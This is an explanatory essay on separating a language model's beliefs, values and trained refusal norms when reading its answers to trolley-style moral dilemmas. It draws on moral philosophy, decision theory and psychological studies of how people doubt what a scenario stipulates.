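# Separating beliefs from values when interpreting language model answers to hypothetical dilemmas

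## What goes into a model's answer to a hypothetical dilemma

A hypothetical dilemma presents a situation with two or more options, each morally objectionable in some way, and asks the respondent to judge the options or choose between them. Philosophers write such dilemmas to test moral principles, and psychologists use them to study how people judge right and wrong. In recent years, researchers have also given them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to try to learn what those models value.

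A model that declines to sacrifice one person to save five may give great weight to not killing. But it could also give that answer because it doubts the sacrifice would save anybody, or because its developer trained it to handle questions about violence in a certain way. Anyone who wants to infer a model's values from its answers has to distinguish between these explanations.

### The trolley cases

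The best-known dilemmas derive from a short example in the philosopher Philippa Foot's (1967) essay *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. The driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two narrow tracks, with five workmen on one and one on the other. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one person would die instead of five, yet most of us want the driver to steer towards the one man and are appalled at the idea of the judge framing an innocent one. Foot asked which principle explains the difference.

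Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) gave the two cases that most later work uses. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and a passer-by can throw a switch that turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Thomson thought it permissible to throw the switch. In the footbridge case, you stand on a bridge over the track next to a very fat man who is leaning over the railing. If you shoved him into the trolley's path, his weight would stop it before it reached the five. Everyone Thomson asked said the shove would be wrong. A New Statesman column (2025) points out that modern retellings often replace the fat man with a man wearing a heavy backpack.

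Philosophers still disagree about why the verdicts differ. Foot proposed that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. Thomson objected that the passer-by at the switch would be killing one man to help five, yet is permitted to do so. She argued instead that shoving a man off a bridge infringes one of his rights, even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning a trolley infringes no one's.

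These arguments depend on stipulations, which are facts the respondent must take as given, whatever they would expect in real life. Foot stipulated that anyone on the track the driver enters "is bound to be killed". Thomson made the reader "an expert on trolleys" who knows that a heavy weight will stop one.

Foot acknowledged that this is artificial. In real life, she wrote, the man on the track might find a foothold on the tunnel wall and cling on while the tram went by, and the driver would not then jump off and kill him with a crowbar. The judge, however, needs his victim dead. So a reader might think worse of the judge merely because the judge's victim is more certain to die. Foot put the uncertainty aside because she was asking whether it is worse to aim at a death than to foresee one. Treating both deaths as certain keeps readers' beliefs about the likelihood of each death from affecting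 their answer to that question of value.

A dilemma's stipulations can settle the facts only if the reader accepts them. This is harder in the footbridge case, where the reader has to believe that one man's body will stop a runaway trolley, than in the switch case, where the reader only has to believe that a switch works. If the man's body doesn't stop the trolley, pushing him means that six people die instead of five.

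No story specifies everything, either. Thomson remarked that the five on the track might be Mafia members in workmen's clothing who had tied the sixth man down in the hope that somebody would turn the trolley onto him. That would reverse the verdict, and the usual telling doesn't rule it out, but readers assume it isn't the case.

The method of cases means arguing from judgments about invented scenarios. For a long time, philosophers mostly consulted their own judgments or tried a case on students and colleagues. *Experimental Philosophy* (Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen, 2026) describes a more systematic version, in which researchers give participants a short written scenario, called a vignette, and ask one or more questions about it. In a true experiment, they also write several versions of the vignette that differ in some chosen feature and randomly assign participants to them, so they can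 attribute a difference in the answers to that feature. Psychologists such as Joshua Greene have used the switch and footbridge cases this way since the early 2000s to study how emotion and deliberation compete in moral judgment.

### How researchers question a model

The prompt is the text that a researcher sends to a model. It can include a system prompt, an opening block of instructions in which a developer sets the model's role and rules. Consumer chatbots normally run with a system prompt, but a researcher who uses the model through a programming interface can leave it out.

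A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for each possible next token,

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

and the software around it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick usually involves chance, and a setting known as temperature controls how strongly it favours the likeliest tokens. The same prompt can therefore yield "Yes" on one occasion and "No" on the next. A single reply is one draw from a distribution, and researchers draw many.

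In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026), for example, sent each dilemma to each model 1,000 times, with default settings and no system prompt. Using wording from an earlier study, he mentioned the trolley problem by name without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no together with the number of deaths. He then tried three variants, 100 times each. He reversed the order of "Yes or No" in one, described the scenario in full in another, and in the last asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible instead of "Should I". With 100 replies per variant, the margin of error is at most about ten percentage points, though Himmelreich cautions that repeated replies from one model are not independent in the way the standard formulas assume.

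The replies then need sorting. Himmelreich used four classes: yes, no, refusals, and "other" for replies that engage with the dilemma without clearly answering. A reply that opened with an apology and then discussed the case at length fell into "other". An answer rate is the share of replies in one class, so readers need to know which replies the total includes. If 100 replies contain 30 yeses, 20 noes and 50 refusals, the yes rate is 30% of all replies but 60% of the clear answers, and a headline could use either figure.

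*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) divides a language model's training into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. The resulting base model continues a passage plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions; after a trolley story, it might well produce an exam question or a second trolley story. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it first on selected pairs of prompts and good responses, and then on responses that people have ranked, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless output. This stage largely determines how a chatbot behaves in conversation, including its caution on some topics and its readiness to decline requests.

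Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), for example, describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". A company can revise such a document, so the written policy behind a model's answers can change from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to the dilemmas.

### Belief, value and refusal norm

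Here, a model's belief is what the model treats as true or likely, as shown by the probabilities it states and by how its choices vary. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* offers a more detailed test, using "belief*" for a belief that need not involve consciousness. A language model has the belief* that P if it consistently outputs P when asked, frequently outputs P when P bears on something else, rarely denies P or says it doesn't know, commonly draws the obvious consequences, and keeps doing all this until new evidence arrives. For example, a model that believes* the man's body will stop the trolley will say so when asked directly. It will also write that the trolley stops if asked to continue the story, and count five survivors when it adds up the outcome.

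A value is the weight that a model's choices give to an outcome, or to a kind of act, when its beliefs are held fixed. *AI Wellbeing (2025)* quotes a definition of desire from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that also holds beliefs fixed. On this definition, to desire something is to be ready to do what would probably bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Someone who wants the five to live but thinks the shove is useless will not shove, so an observer has to know the person's beliefs to infer the desire from the act. The next section includes this dependence in a formal model of choice.

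A refusal norm is a trained rule or default about whether and how to answer a kind of question, and it applies regardless of which option the model would rank higher. It may lead the model to refuse outright, or to answer "no" to anything that sounds like a request to approve violence.

A developer who trains a model to stay out of such questions has made a moral choice, but the resulting refusal norm affects the model's answers differently from a value. A value should make the answer depend on what is in the scenario, such as how many people are on the track and what happens to them, while a refusal norm makes it depend on features of the question, such as whether the user is asking for advice or for a judgment about a third party. Himmelreich draws a similar distinction when he argues that a failure to engage is no evidence of a model's underlying moral stance. The distinction will not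 always be clear. For example, a model has to detect violence in the scenario before it can apply a norm against recommending violence.

None of these definitions requires a model to have a mind. Philosophers disagree about whether models have minds, as Millière and Buckner show. Some regard talk of a model's beliefs as a category error, while others argue that anyone who says a model literally answered a question must also grant it the beliefs and intentions that answering involves. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute by using the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, stresses that these terms are stipulative. They use interpretivists' criteria for belief (roughly, that a system's behaviour makes sense if one reads it as believing) without the claim that meeting those criteria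 amounts to really believing.

Instability is a more practical worry. If a model's answers flip whenever someone rewords the question, the model may not have even a quasi-belief or quasi-value. Himmelreich treats the existence of a stable disposition as a separate hypothesis, which agreement across differently worded prompts would support. This seems right, because a researcher who speaks of a model's values is making a prediction, which could be wrong, that its choices will be consistent with one another.

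### Four readings of one answer

Suppose a model receives Thomson's footbridge case with a demand for a short reply, and answers: "No, I would not push him."

The model may not treat the shove as a way to stop the train. Nearly everything in its training text about trains and human bodies suggests that a body would not stop a train, and one sentence stipulating that it would may not outweigh that. If so, the model might value the five lives highly and still answer no, because it treats the five as lost either way. Its answer should then change if a researcher makes the rescue more believable and changes nothing else.

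The model may instead accept that the shove would work but make choices that give heavy weight to avoiding killing. Making the rescue more believable would then make little difference, but putting more people on the track might change the answer if that weight has a limit.

A norm against endorsing violence would produce the same answer. The question of whether to push a man to his death closely resembles requests that post-training taught the model to decline. If the question were worded differently, the same model might rank pushing him above doing nothing.

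The response format, such as yes or no, labelled options, a rating scale or free text, may also affect the answer. A yes-or-no question leaves no room for "permissible, but I would hesitate", so a model whose longer answer would have been divided has to choose one side. It may choose "no" because it is biased towards that word or towards whichever option comes last. Cognitive scientists would call this a gap between competence and performance, meaning that something unrelated to the ability being tested interferes with showing it. Millière and Buckner apply this distinction to language models.

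Several of these factors can operate together. Mild doubt that the shove would work and a moderate objection to killing may produce a firm "no" when neither would alone. Asking the model for its reasons does not establish which factors produced the answer, because the explanation is also generated text shaped by post-training.

### Five steps from scenario to reply

It helps to divide the route from scenario to reply into five steps, each of which can go its own way:

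1. Accepting what the scenario stipulates. Does the model treat it as settled that the man's weight will stop the trolley?
2. Filling in what the scenario leaves out. Who are the five, could they jump clear, and will the person who pushes go to prison?
3. Weighing the outcomes and the acts that lead to them. How much do five lives count against one, and does it matter that the one dies by a shove?
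4. Deciding whether to answer. Does a refusal norm block the reply, or replace it with a stock one?
5. Fitting the reply to the response format. What happens to a divided or qualified answer when only "yes" and "no" are on offer?

Beliefs affect the first two steps, values affect the weighing, and refusal norms affect the decision whether to answer. The list sorts possible causes and does not imply that a neural network goes through five stages in this order.

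How a developer should fix an unwanted answer depends on which step produced it. If the model has a false belief, the developer can supply better information in the prompt or in training. If it has an unwanted value, it needs different training. If it is following a refusal norm, the developer needs to change the policy, perhaps only by deciding that philosophy students should get a straight answer. Sometimes nothing needs fixing. When a user insists that pushing a stranger off a bridge will certainly save five lives, the model should express some doubt, even if the same doubt spoils a thought experiment.

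A wrong diagnosis can do harm. If the developer mistook the model's disbelief for an excessive reluctance to kill and trained it to accept sacrifices more readily, the model would still doubt that the shove works. It would also be more willing to sacrifice people whenever it had no such doubt.

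## Why a choice alone cannot separate beliefs from values

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, gives each option a score. List the outcomes the option might have, multiply the probability of each by its value, and add up the products:

score of an option = Σ (probability of outcome × value of outcome).

A rational agent scores each option by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its value and adding the products, then takes the option with the highest score. An observer who sees only the choice learns something about these products, but can't work out the probabilities and values separately, because many different combinations give the same product.

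In the footbridge case, let each of the five lives saved count for 1, and let standing still score 0. Someone who is certain that the shove will work, but counts killing the man as a loss of 10, scores pushing at 5 − 10 = −5. Someone who gives the shove only a 20% chance of working, but counts the killing as a loss of 2, scores it at 0.2 × 5 − 2 = −1. Both refuse to push, so an observer who sees only the refusal can't tell them apart, even though the second person would push if the shove were sure to work and the first would not.

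### Reading beliefs from bets

In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed, in the essay "Truth and Probability", a way to measure both quantities from preferences between gambles. He began with what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth does not matter to the person in itself. Suppose a woman prefers a week in Rome (A) to a week at home (B). Offer her Rome if a coin lands heads and home if it lands tails, or the reverse. If she is indifferent between the two gambles, she must think heads and tails equally likely, however much she prefers Rome. Even chances then provide a scale of value, because a prize that she finds exactly as good as an even chance of A or B lies halfway between them. With that scale one can measure her probability for some other event E. Find the sure prize C that she finds as good as "A if E happens, B if not", and

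P(E) = (value of C − value of B) / (value of A − value of B).

This works only if she does not care about E for its own sake. The footbridge case fails that condition, because somebody standing on the footbridge cares a great deal about whether the trolley stops.

The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences among acts meet certain conditions, they fit expected utility with a single probability function, which one could take to be the person's beliefs. The economist Edi Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, objects that this uniqueness depends on a convention. Savage's model treats a prize as worth the same to the person in every state of the world, and no choice could confirm or refute that. Suppose we multiply the probability of each state s by a positive number γ(s) that differs between states, divide the value of every prize in that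 state by the same γ(s), and rescale the probabilities to add up to one. Every product of probability and value changes by the same factor, so the same choices also fit different beliefs.

A well-known example comes from the economist Robert Aumann, who put it to Savage in correspondence published in 1987, including the *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. Mrs. Smith faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) discusses a version in which a decision theorist offers her husband, a surgeon who knows the procedure, bets on the outcome to find out how likely he thinks she is to survive. Suppose he thinks her chances are even, but money would be worth only a quarter as much to him without her. He will then bet like someone who puts her chances at 80% and would value money equally either way, because the ratio of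 0.5 × 1 to 0.5 × 0.25 is the same as the ratio of 0.8 to 0.2.

Some distortions can be detected because they make a person's bets change with the size of the prize. Baccelli imagines a husband who would become more cautious if his wife died, so that a sum x is worth x to him if she lives but only √x if she dies. He thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. For a prize of 100, he would rather bet on some event that has a 10% chance and happens only if she lives (0.1 × 100 = 10) than on her death (0.5 × √100 = 5). For a prize of 9, he would rather bet on her death, since 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 is more than 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. Savage's conditions exclude anyone whose bets switch in this way, but not the first husband, for whom every sum loses the same fraction of its value.

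Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, give life insurance as a case where utility naturally depends on which event occurs, since people may value money differently if they die. One can still pick out a single probability function by fixing the scale of the utilities by convention, and they propose a convention that preserves standard results about investment. But they acknowledge that the resulting probabilities need not be what the person believes. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares two formal systems of this kind and finds that one depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability while the other yields a unique answer. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices, such as what Mr. Smith would prefer if the probabilities were different.

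A hypothetical dilemma asks for just that kind of preference, and it removes the ambiguity as long as the respondent accepts what it stipulates.

### What economists assumed about expectations

Economists who study real decisions have usually dealt with the ambiguity by assuming that people know the true odds, which they call rational expectations, so that only preferences remain to be inferred. Manski (2004) argues in *Measuring Expectations* that this assumption has seriously damaged the field's credibility. Labour economists disagree about how much a degree adds to earnings, and a teenager trying to work out what it would add to hers faces the same problem. The wrong assumption can also reverse a finding. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate their future earnings, a researcher who assumes that they take it into account may conclude that they don't care about earnings.

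Manski's other example is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder, and if the responder rejects the split, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people prefer fairness. Manski worked out the best offer for six kinds of proposer, one for each combination of two sets of preferences and three sets of beliefs. Selfish proposers maximise their own expected payoff, while fair-minded ones maximise the expected product of the two payoffs. For a sum of $100, the best offers are as follows.

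| Proposer's belief about the chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of half | $25 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of half | $50 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% only for the whole sum | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six offer an even split, and two of those four are selfish. The same difficulty arises when language models play games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the value of an action depends partly on how the other player will respond and what happens in later rounds, so this value can change with the model's assumptions about both even if the model's preferences stay the same.

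A researcher who gives a model the footbridge case and reads "no" as a judgment about killing is also assuming rational expectations, in a sense. The odds stipulated in the story are the true ones, and the researcher assumes that the model believes them. Manski recommended asking people for their probabilities instead of assuming them.

### Agents that may not be rational

Savage and the economists assumed that the agent picks the option with the highest score. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider a program meant to infer a person's reward function, a numerical score for each action in each situation, from the person's behaviour. They call whatever turns the rewards into behaviour a planner, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

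"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner (a rule that turns reward functions into behaviour) that produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the same behaviour. Further observation would not help, because the argument already assumes that the observer can predict everything the person will do.

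Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. One absurd explanation pairs a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. Another pairs a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. Any sensible account of the person also has a reversed version of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite of everything and consistently chooses badly. This part of the argument is less formal than the first, since the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

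A model that won't push the man might want him dead and be very bad at getting what it wants. Nobody takes this explanation seriously, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reasons for dismissing it come from what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and how they tend to make mistakes, rather than from the behaviour. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions. It is less clear which of them apply to a language model. A planner that ignores rewards is an absurd account of a person, but it is a fair description of a chatbot whose refusal norm makes it say no whatever is at stake.

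### An agent with a default

To get any further, a researcher has to assume some connection between a model's beliefs and its choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, use a fairly loose one, borrowed from economics. Their agent sees some evidence x and forms a belief about an unknown state of the world θ, such as whether a patient has heart disease. It then settles on a probability q(a) of taking each action a. It is a perturbed utility maximiser if those probabilities make

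Σ q(a) × EU(a) − C(q)

as large as possible. EU(a) is the expected utility of the action according to the agent's own belief, and C is a penalty that depends only on the probabilities. Without the penalty, the agent would take the best action every time. The penalty has to be strictly convex, or bowl-shaped, which guarantees a single best mixture and allows the agent to choose the second-best action some of the time. The definition also requires that beliefs matter, in that some change of belief must alter how at least two actions compare.

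Different penalties describe different agents. Yamin and colleagues describe, for example, an agent that weighs expected utility against a penalty for departing from its default policy, which is a set of probabilities. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Similarly, developers often penalise a model in post-training for moving too far from an earlier version of itself.

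A default of this kind can represent a refusal norm, because it gives the odds of each answer before the agent considers any consequences. If training has taught a language model to say no to questions about violence, its default odds of answering "push" are equally low whether five or fifty people are on the track. This use extends the formal model of Yamin and colleagues, who were studying medical diagnosis. In the training procedures, the default is the earlier version of the language model, which may or may not have learned the norm.

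Even this framework needs a restriction, so Yamin and colleagues let utility depend on the action and the true state of the world, but not on the evidence. Otherwise, one could explain any behaviour by saying that the agent likes to act that way when it sees that evidence, and beliefs would have no role. For example, a model that diagnoses heart disease whenever it sees a certain abnormality on a heart trace may believe that the abnormality indicates disease, or it may simply like giving that diagnosis to patients with such a trace. Yamin and colleagues concede that "there is no observable distinction" between the two, and they choose to count as belief any part of the model's decisions that carries information about the true state. By the same convention, if a model becomes more reluctant to push with each detail that makes the rescue less likely, that reluctance counts as doubt about the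 rescue.

### One break-even number, three explanations

When there are only two options, the agent with a default has a simple formula. Its probability of each option is proportional to the default probability multiplied by an exponential function of the option's expected utility. For the footbridge case this gives

log-odds of pushing = d + (N × p − w) / t.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of pushing to the probability of not pushing, so zero means the two are equally likely. N is the number of lives saved if the shove works, p is the model's belief about the chance that it works, and w is the weight on killing the man, counted in lives. The norm's effect is d, the log-odds under the default policy alone, which is negative if the norm discourages pushing. The noise is t, and the larger it is, the less the consequences influence the choice.

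The break-even number N* is the number of lives at which the model is equally likely to push or not. Setting the log-odds to zero gives N* × p − w = −d × t, and therefore

N* = (w − d × t) / p.

Suppose a researcher varies the number of people on the track and finds that a model breaks even at ten. At least three accounts fit:

- The model fully accepts that the shove will work, counts the killing as heavily as ten lives, and has no norm in play (p = 1, w = 10, d = 0).
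- It gives the shove an even chance and counts the killing as five lives, again with no norm (p = 0.5, w = 5, d = 0).
- It accepts that the shove will work and gives killing the man no more weight than one life, but a norm against endorsing violence adds the equivalent of nine more (p = 1, w = 1, d × t = −9).

Collecting more answers does not help if only N varies. Let t be 1 in the first and third accounts and 0.5 in the second. The formula then reduces to N − 10 in all three, so they predict the same probability of pushing at every number of lives. Such an experiment can recover only the slope, p / t, and the intercept, d − w / t, and these two values are not enough to determine the four unknowns p, t, d and w. In the third account, a model would by default push in about one of every 8,000 replies, but it pushes half the time when ten people are on the track.

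The formula is a simplification. It gives the twentieth life as much weight as the first, which people often don't do, and it assumes that enough lives can always outweigh the norm. If a model's default probability of pushing is exactly zero, d is minus infinity and no break-even number exists.

### What would break the tie

One remedy is to measure a term independently. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) follows Manski's advice by giving a language model clinical evidence and asking for both a decision and the probability that the patient has the condition. The researchers treat that probability as the model's belief when they infer how it weighs different errors. In the footbridge case, a trustworthy report that p = 0.5 would rule out the first and third accounts above. But it would establish only that w − d × t = 5, which doesn't separate the weight on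 killing from the pull of the norm. The report may also be untrustworthy. Yamin and colleagues found that models' decisions contained information about the patients that their stated probabilities left out, though little in the strongest models.

A researcher can also fix a term instead of measuring it. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes models that are told the utilities explicitly, in varied wording, and learn to act on them without changing their underlying belief. This method suits a developer who wants a model to apply someone else's values, but it can't reveal the values a model already has.

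The remaining approach is to change only one term and see whether the break-even number N* changes. If a more believable rescue raised p from 0.5 to 1 in the second account, N* would fall from 10 to 5. In the other two accounts, p is already 1, so N* would stay the same. But changing only one term is difficult. For example, replacing the man with a runaway cart makes the rescue more believable, which raises p, but it also removes the killing.

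### Whether there is always a fact to find

All this assumes that a model has a definite p, w and d for the experiments to uncover. Some philosophers would question that, for people as well as models. In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett contrasts two views of belief. Realists think that whether someone has a given belief is an objective matter of what is going on inside them, like whether they have a virus. On the other view, which Dennett calls interpretationism, it is more like whether they have style or talent.

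Dennett's *Real Patterns* describes two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Each predicts most of what she does. When their predictions differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, with no pattern that would help either of them improve, and both treat their errors as noise. Dennett thinks this could continue indefinitely, and that no deeper fact would then determine which set of beliefs is really Ella's. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared such rival descriptions to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for the same temperature. Dennett thought this comparison understated the difference, because Brown and Jones can disagree about something as serious as whether Ella will kill herself.

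On this view, some of the ambiguity in a model's answers would remain even if the researcher knew all the facts. Karni's rescaling looks like Davidson's case, since the two descriptions agree about every choice the person could make. But the three accounts of the break-even number agree only as long as the researcher varies nothing but N. They make different predictions once the rescue becomes more believable or the question no longer triggers the norm. Dennett also accepts that an interpretation can be plainly wrong, for instance if its defender has to claim that Ella thought the bullets in the gun were foil-wrapped chocolates. So an interpretationist has as much reason as a realist to run the experiments. Suppose that afterwards two accounts still predict the model's choices equally well, one by attributing a little more doubt to the model and the other by attributing a little more weight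 on killing. A realist will think that one of them is true and the evidence can't show which, while an interpretationist will think there is nothing more to know. In either case, the researcher would not be justified in reporting a single value for w.

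## How people reject or rewrite what a scenario stipulates

When a dilemma stipulates that a sacrifice will save five people, the researcher is trying to set p, the probability the respondent assigns to the sacrifice working, to 1. Psychologists have tested whether this succeeds by asking people what they think would happen in the scenario. Most give the sacrifice less than a 100% chance of working, and their doubts predict their choices.

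In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) used the term "unconscious realism" for the tendency to replace a dilemma's unrealistic assumptions with more realistic ones without noticing. They were studying whether people object more to a killing when the killer uses muscular force, as in a push. Participants might object to a push because they doubted it would work, rather than because it involved force, so after the moral questions the researchers asked them what they would expect to happen in real life. People who expected a worse result from an action endorsed it less.

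An imported belief is a real-world assumption a respondent brings to a scenario that contradicts or goes beyond what the scenario stipulates. One example is the expectation that a person's body won't stop a trolley.

### Doubts about the rescue

Respondents can doubt more than one outcome in a dilemma with two options. In *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, Shou and Song (2017) asked respondents for four probabilities: that the five people survive if the respondent sacrifices one person, that the one dies in that case, that the five die if the respondent does nothing, and that the one then survives.

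One study used two scenarios. In the car dilemma, you are driving a truck near a cliff when a car with five people in it stops in front of you, and you can either hit it or swerve into a bystander. In the hostage dilemma, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless you push an innocent man called James off a cliff. In a first experiment with 112 people, 82% thought it morally better to swerve, but only 47% thought it better to push James.

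In a second experiment with 401 people, the text stated all four outcomes, including that the five "will not die" if James does, but people still doubted it. Shou and Song's regression results imply roughly the following average beliefs, if anyone who doesn't die counts as a survivor.

| | Car dilemma | Hostage dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the five survive if you sacrifice the one | 74% | 40% |
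| Chance that the five survive if you do nothing | 26% | 32% |
| Expected survivors if you sacrifice the one | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Expected survivors if you do nothing | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Both dilemmas stipulate five survivors against one. But by the respondents' own estimates, swerving the truck saves about two extra lives, while pushing James saves almost none. Someone who cared only about the number of survivors could easily refuse to push him.

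Shou and Song concluded that beliefs influence choices without fully explaining them, partly because almost everyone who refused the sacrifice still gave it the higher expected value. That comparison is hard to rely on because their printed formula subtracts the probability that people survive in places where it should add it. Their regressions are more informative. After they adjusted for the four probabilities, the difference between the two dilemmas remained statistically significant in the first experiment (p = 0.002) but was no longer significant in the second (p = 0.099).

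In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020) gave 84 people nine "personal" dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, and nine "impersonal" ones, such as the switch case. Participants gave the five a 100% chance of surviving in only 14% of ratings, but gave the one a 100% chance of dying in 38%. People seem to find the harm easier to believe than the benefit.

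In the switch case, participants thought the five had an 84% chance of surviving, on average, if the trolley was diverted, and 55% chose to divert it. In the footbridge case, the average was 69%, and 24% chose to push. Across all the dilemmas, a rise of one standard deviation in the believed chance of rescue doubled the odds of choosing the sacrifice. But after Shou and colleagues adjusted for all four beliefs, the odds of choosing the sacrifice were still about three and a half times as high in the impersonal dilemmas as in the personal ones. Doubt about the rescue therefore contributes to the difference between the switch and footbridge cases, but leaves much of that difference unexplained.

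### "Will" and "100%"

People may reject or rewrite what a scenario stipulates partly because of its wording. Dilemmas usually state that something "will" happen, and in ordinary speech "will" often expresses an expectation. Someone who says a battery will last an hour and a half isn't ruling out other possibilities.

In a second study, Shou and colleagues randomly assigned 272 other people to one of two versions of eight dilemmas. One version described the outcomes with "will", and the other gave each a "100% chance". The numerical version raised the share of people choosing the sacrifice by 4 to 14 percentage points in each of the seven dilemmas with reported figures. In the footbridge case, the share rose from 36% to 43%.

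This fits the idea that "will" leaves room for doubt, but Shou and colleagues did not ask these participants for their probabilities, so they did not show that the numbers removed it. They acknowledge that people who distrust a claim may also distrust "100%", and that numbers may make people think in a more calculating way. The numerical version also replaces the verbal version's "the individual will die" with a "100% chance of one death", which makes the victim seem less of a person. A better test would change only the expression of certainty.

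Even with the numbers, most people would not push. Some may still have doubted that the rescue would work, but others presumably accepted that it would and objected to the killing.

Numerical stipulations also let a researcher check whether respondents use the numbers. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, varied both the lives at stake and the stated probabilities, and compared people's judgments with what they call the expected ratio:

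expected ratio = (number who might be saved × chance of saving them) / (number who might be killed × chance of killing them).

For example, a 50% chance of killing two people counts the same in this ratio as certainly killing one. Participants' judgments followed the ratio closely when the harm was uncertain, but departed from expected value when the rescue was uncertain. People may have replaced the stated chance of rescue with their own estimate, or they may have accepted it but disliked gambling with a rescue, and it is hard to tell which.

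### A story in which nobody is harmed

In a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, the siblings Julie and Mark decide to have sex while on holiday from college. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, and decide not to do it again. They keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. Haidt and his colleagues wrote the story so that nobody could condemn the couple by pointing to harm.

An interviewer questioned 31 students and answered each objection by pointing to the relevant detail of the story. The share of students who thought the siblings' behaviour was OK rose from 20% to 32% during the interview. The other 68% kept condemning it, often while admitting that they couldn't explain why. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, the "stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons". He took it as evidence that moral judgments come from feelings such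 as disgust and that people find reasons for them afterwards.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had a good reason: they didn't believe the story. The researchers first asked 24 students to rate how believable its details were, from 0 to 100, without asking for any moral judgment.

| Detail of the story | Average believability |
|---|---|
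| They will keep it secret | 83 |
| They will not do it again | 37 |
| It will not damage their relationship | 25 |
| It will have no bad consequences for them or those close to them | 20 |

Every student gave at least one of the four details a rating of 40 or less.

The interviewer's arguments might have overcome this disbelief, so Royzman and colleagues repeated the interview with 28 students. The 21 who disapproved could pick reasons from a list, including that the act would harm the siblings and that it could have harmed them. The interviewer then went through the story's precautions and said "it's a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". At first, the results looked like dumbfounding. Nobody changed their verdict, but 17 of the 21 dropped at least one reason, and 15 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt the act was wrong.

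But Royzman and colleagues then asked whether the students could believe that nothing bad would follow. None of the 21 could, and 19 couldn't believe that the relationship would be unharmed either. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all 17 agreed that they shouldn't have withdrawn their reasons. The interviewer hadn't changed their beliefs. Most said they had felt pressured, or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm would occur.

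A third study estimated how common dumbfounding is after accounting for people's beliefs and principles. It surveyed students three times over a term, four and then two weeks apart, so that they would be less likely to adjust later answers to fit earlier ones. In the first survey, 53 students gave their verdict on Julie and Mark. In the second, they reported whether they believed the story's assurances, and whether they thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if someone is harmed. A student who thinks some harmless acts are wrong has a reason to condemn the siblings even if the story is true.

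Only 14 of the 53 both believed that no harm occurred and held that harmless acts are not wrong. Four of these 14 had answered "not OK", and Royzman and colleagues interviewed them. One withdrew the verdict, another gave up the principle, and a third said he had reported society's view rather than his own. Only the fourth kept the verdict and the principle and admitted that they conflicted. That one person is 1.9% of the 53, which is not significantly different from zero.

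This estimate depends on the denominator. Under this definition, most of the 53 could not have been dumbfounded, because they had reasons available. Of the 14 who had none, one (7%) was dumbfounded, though with so few people the true rate could be considerably higher. Still, the original interviews can't support an estimate of 68%, because anyone who stopped defending a reason was counted as having none.

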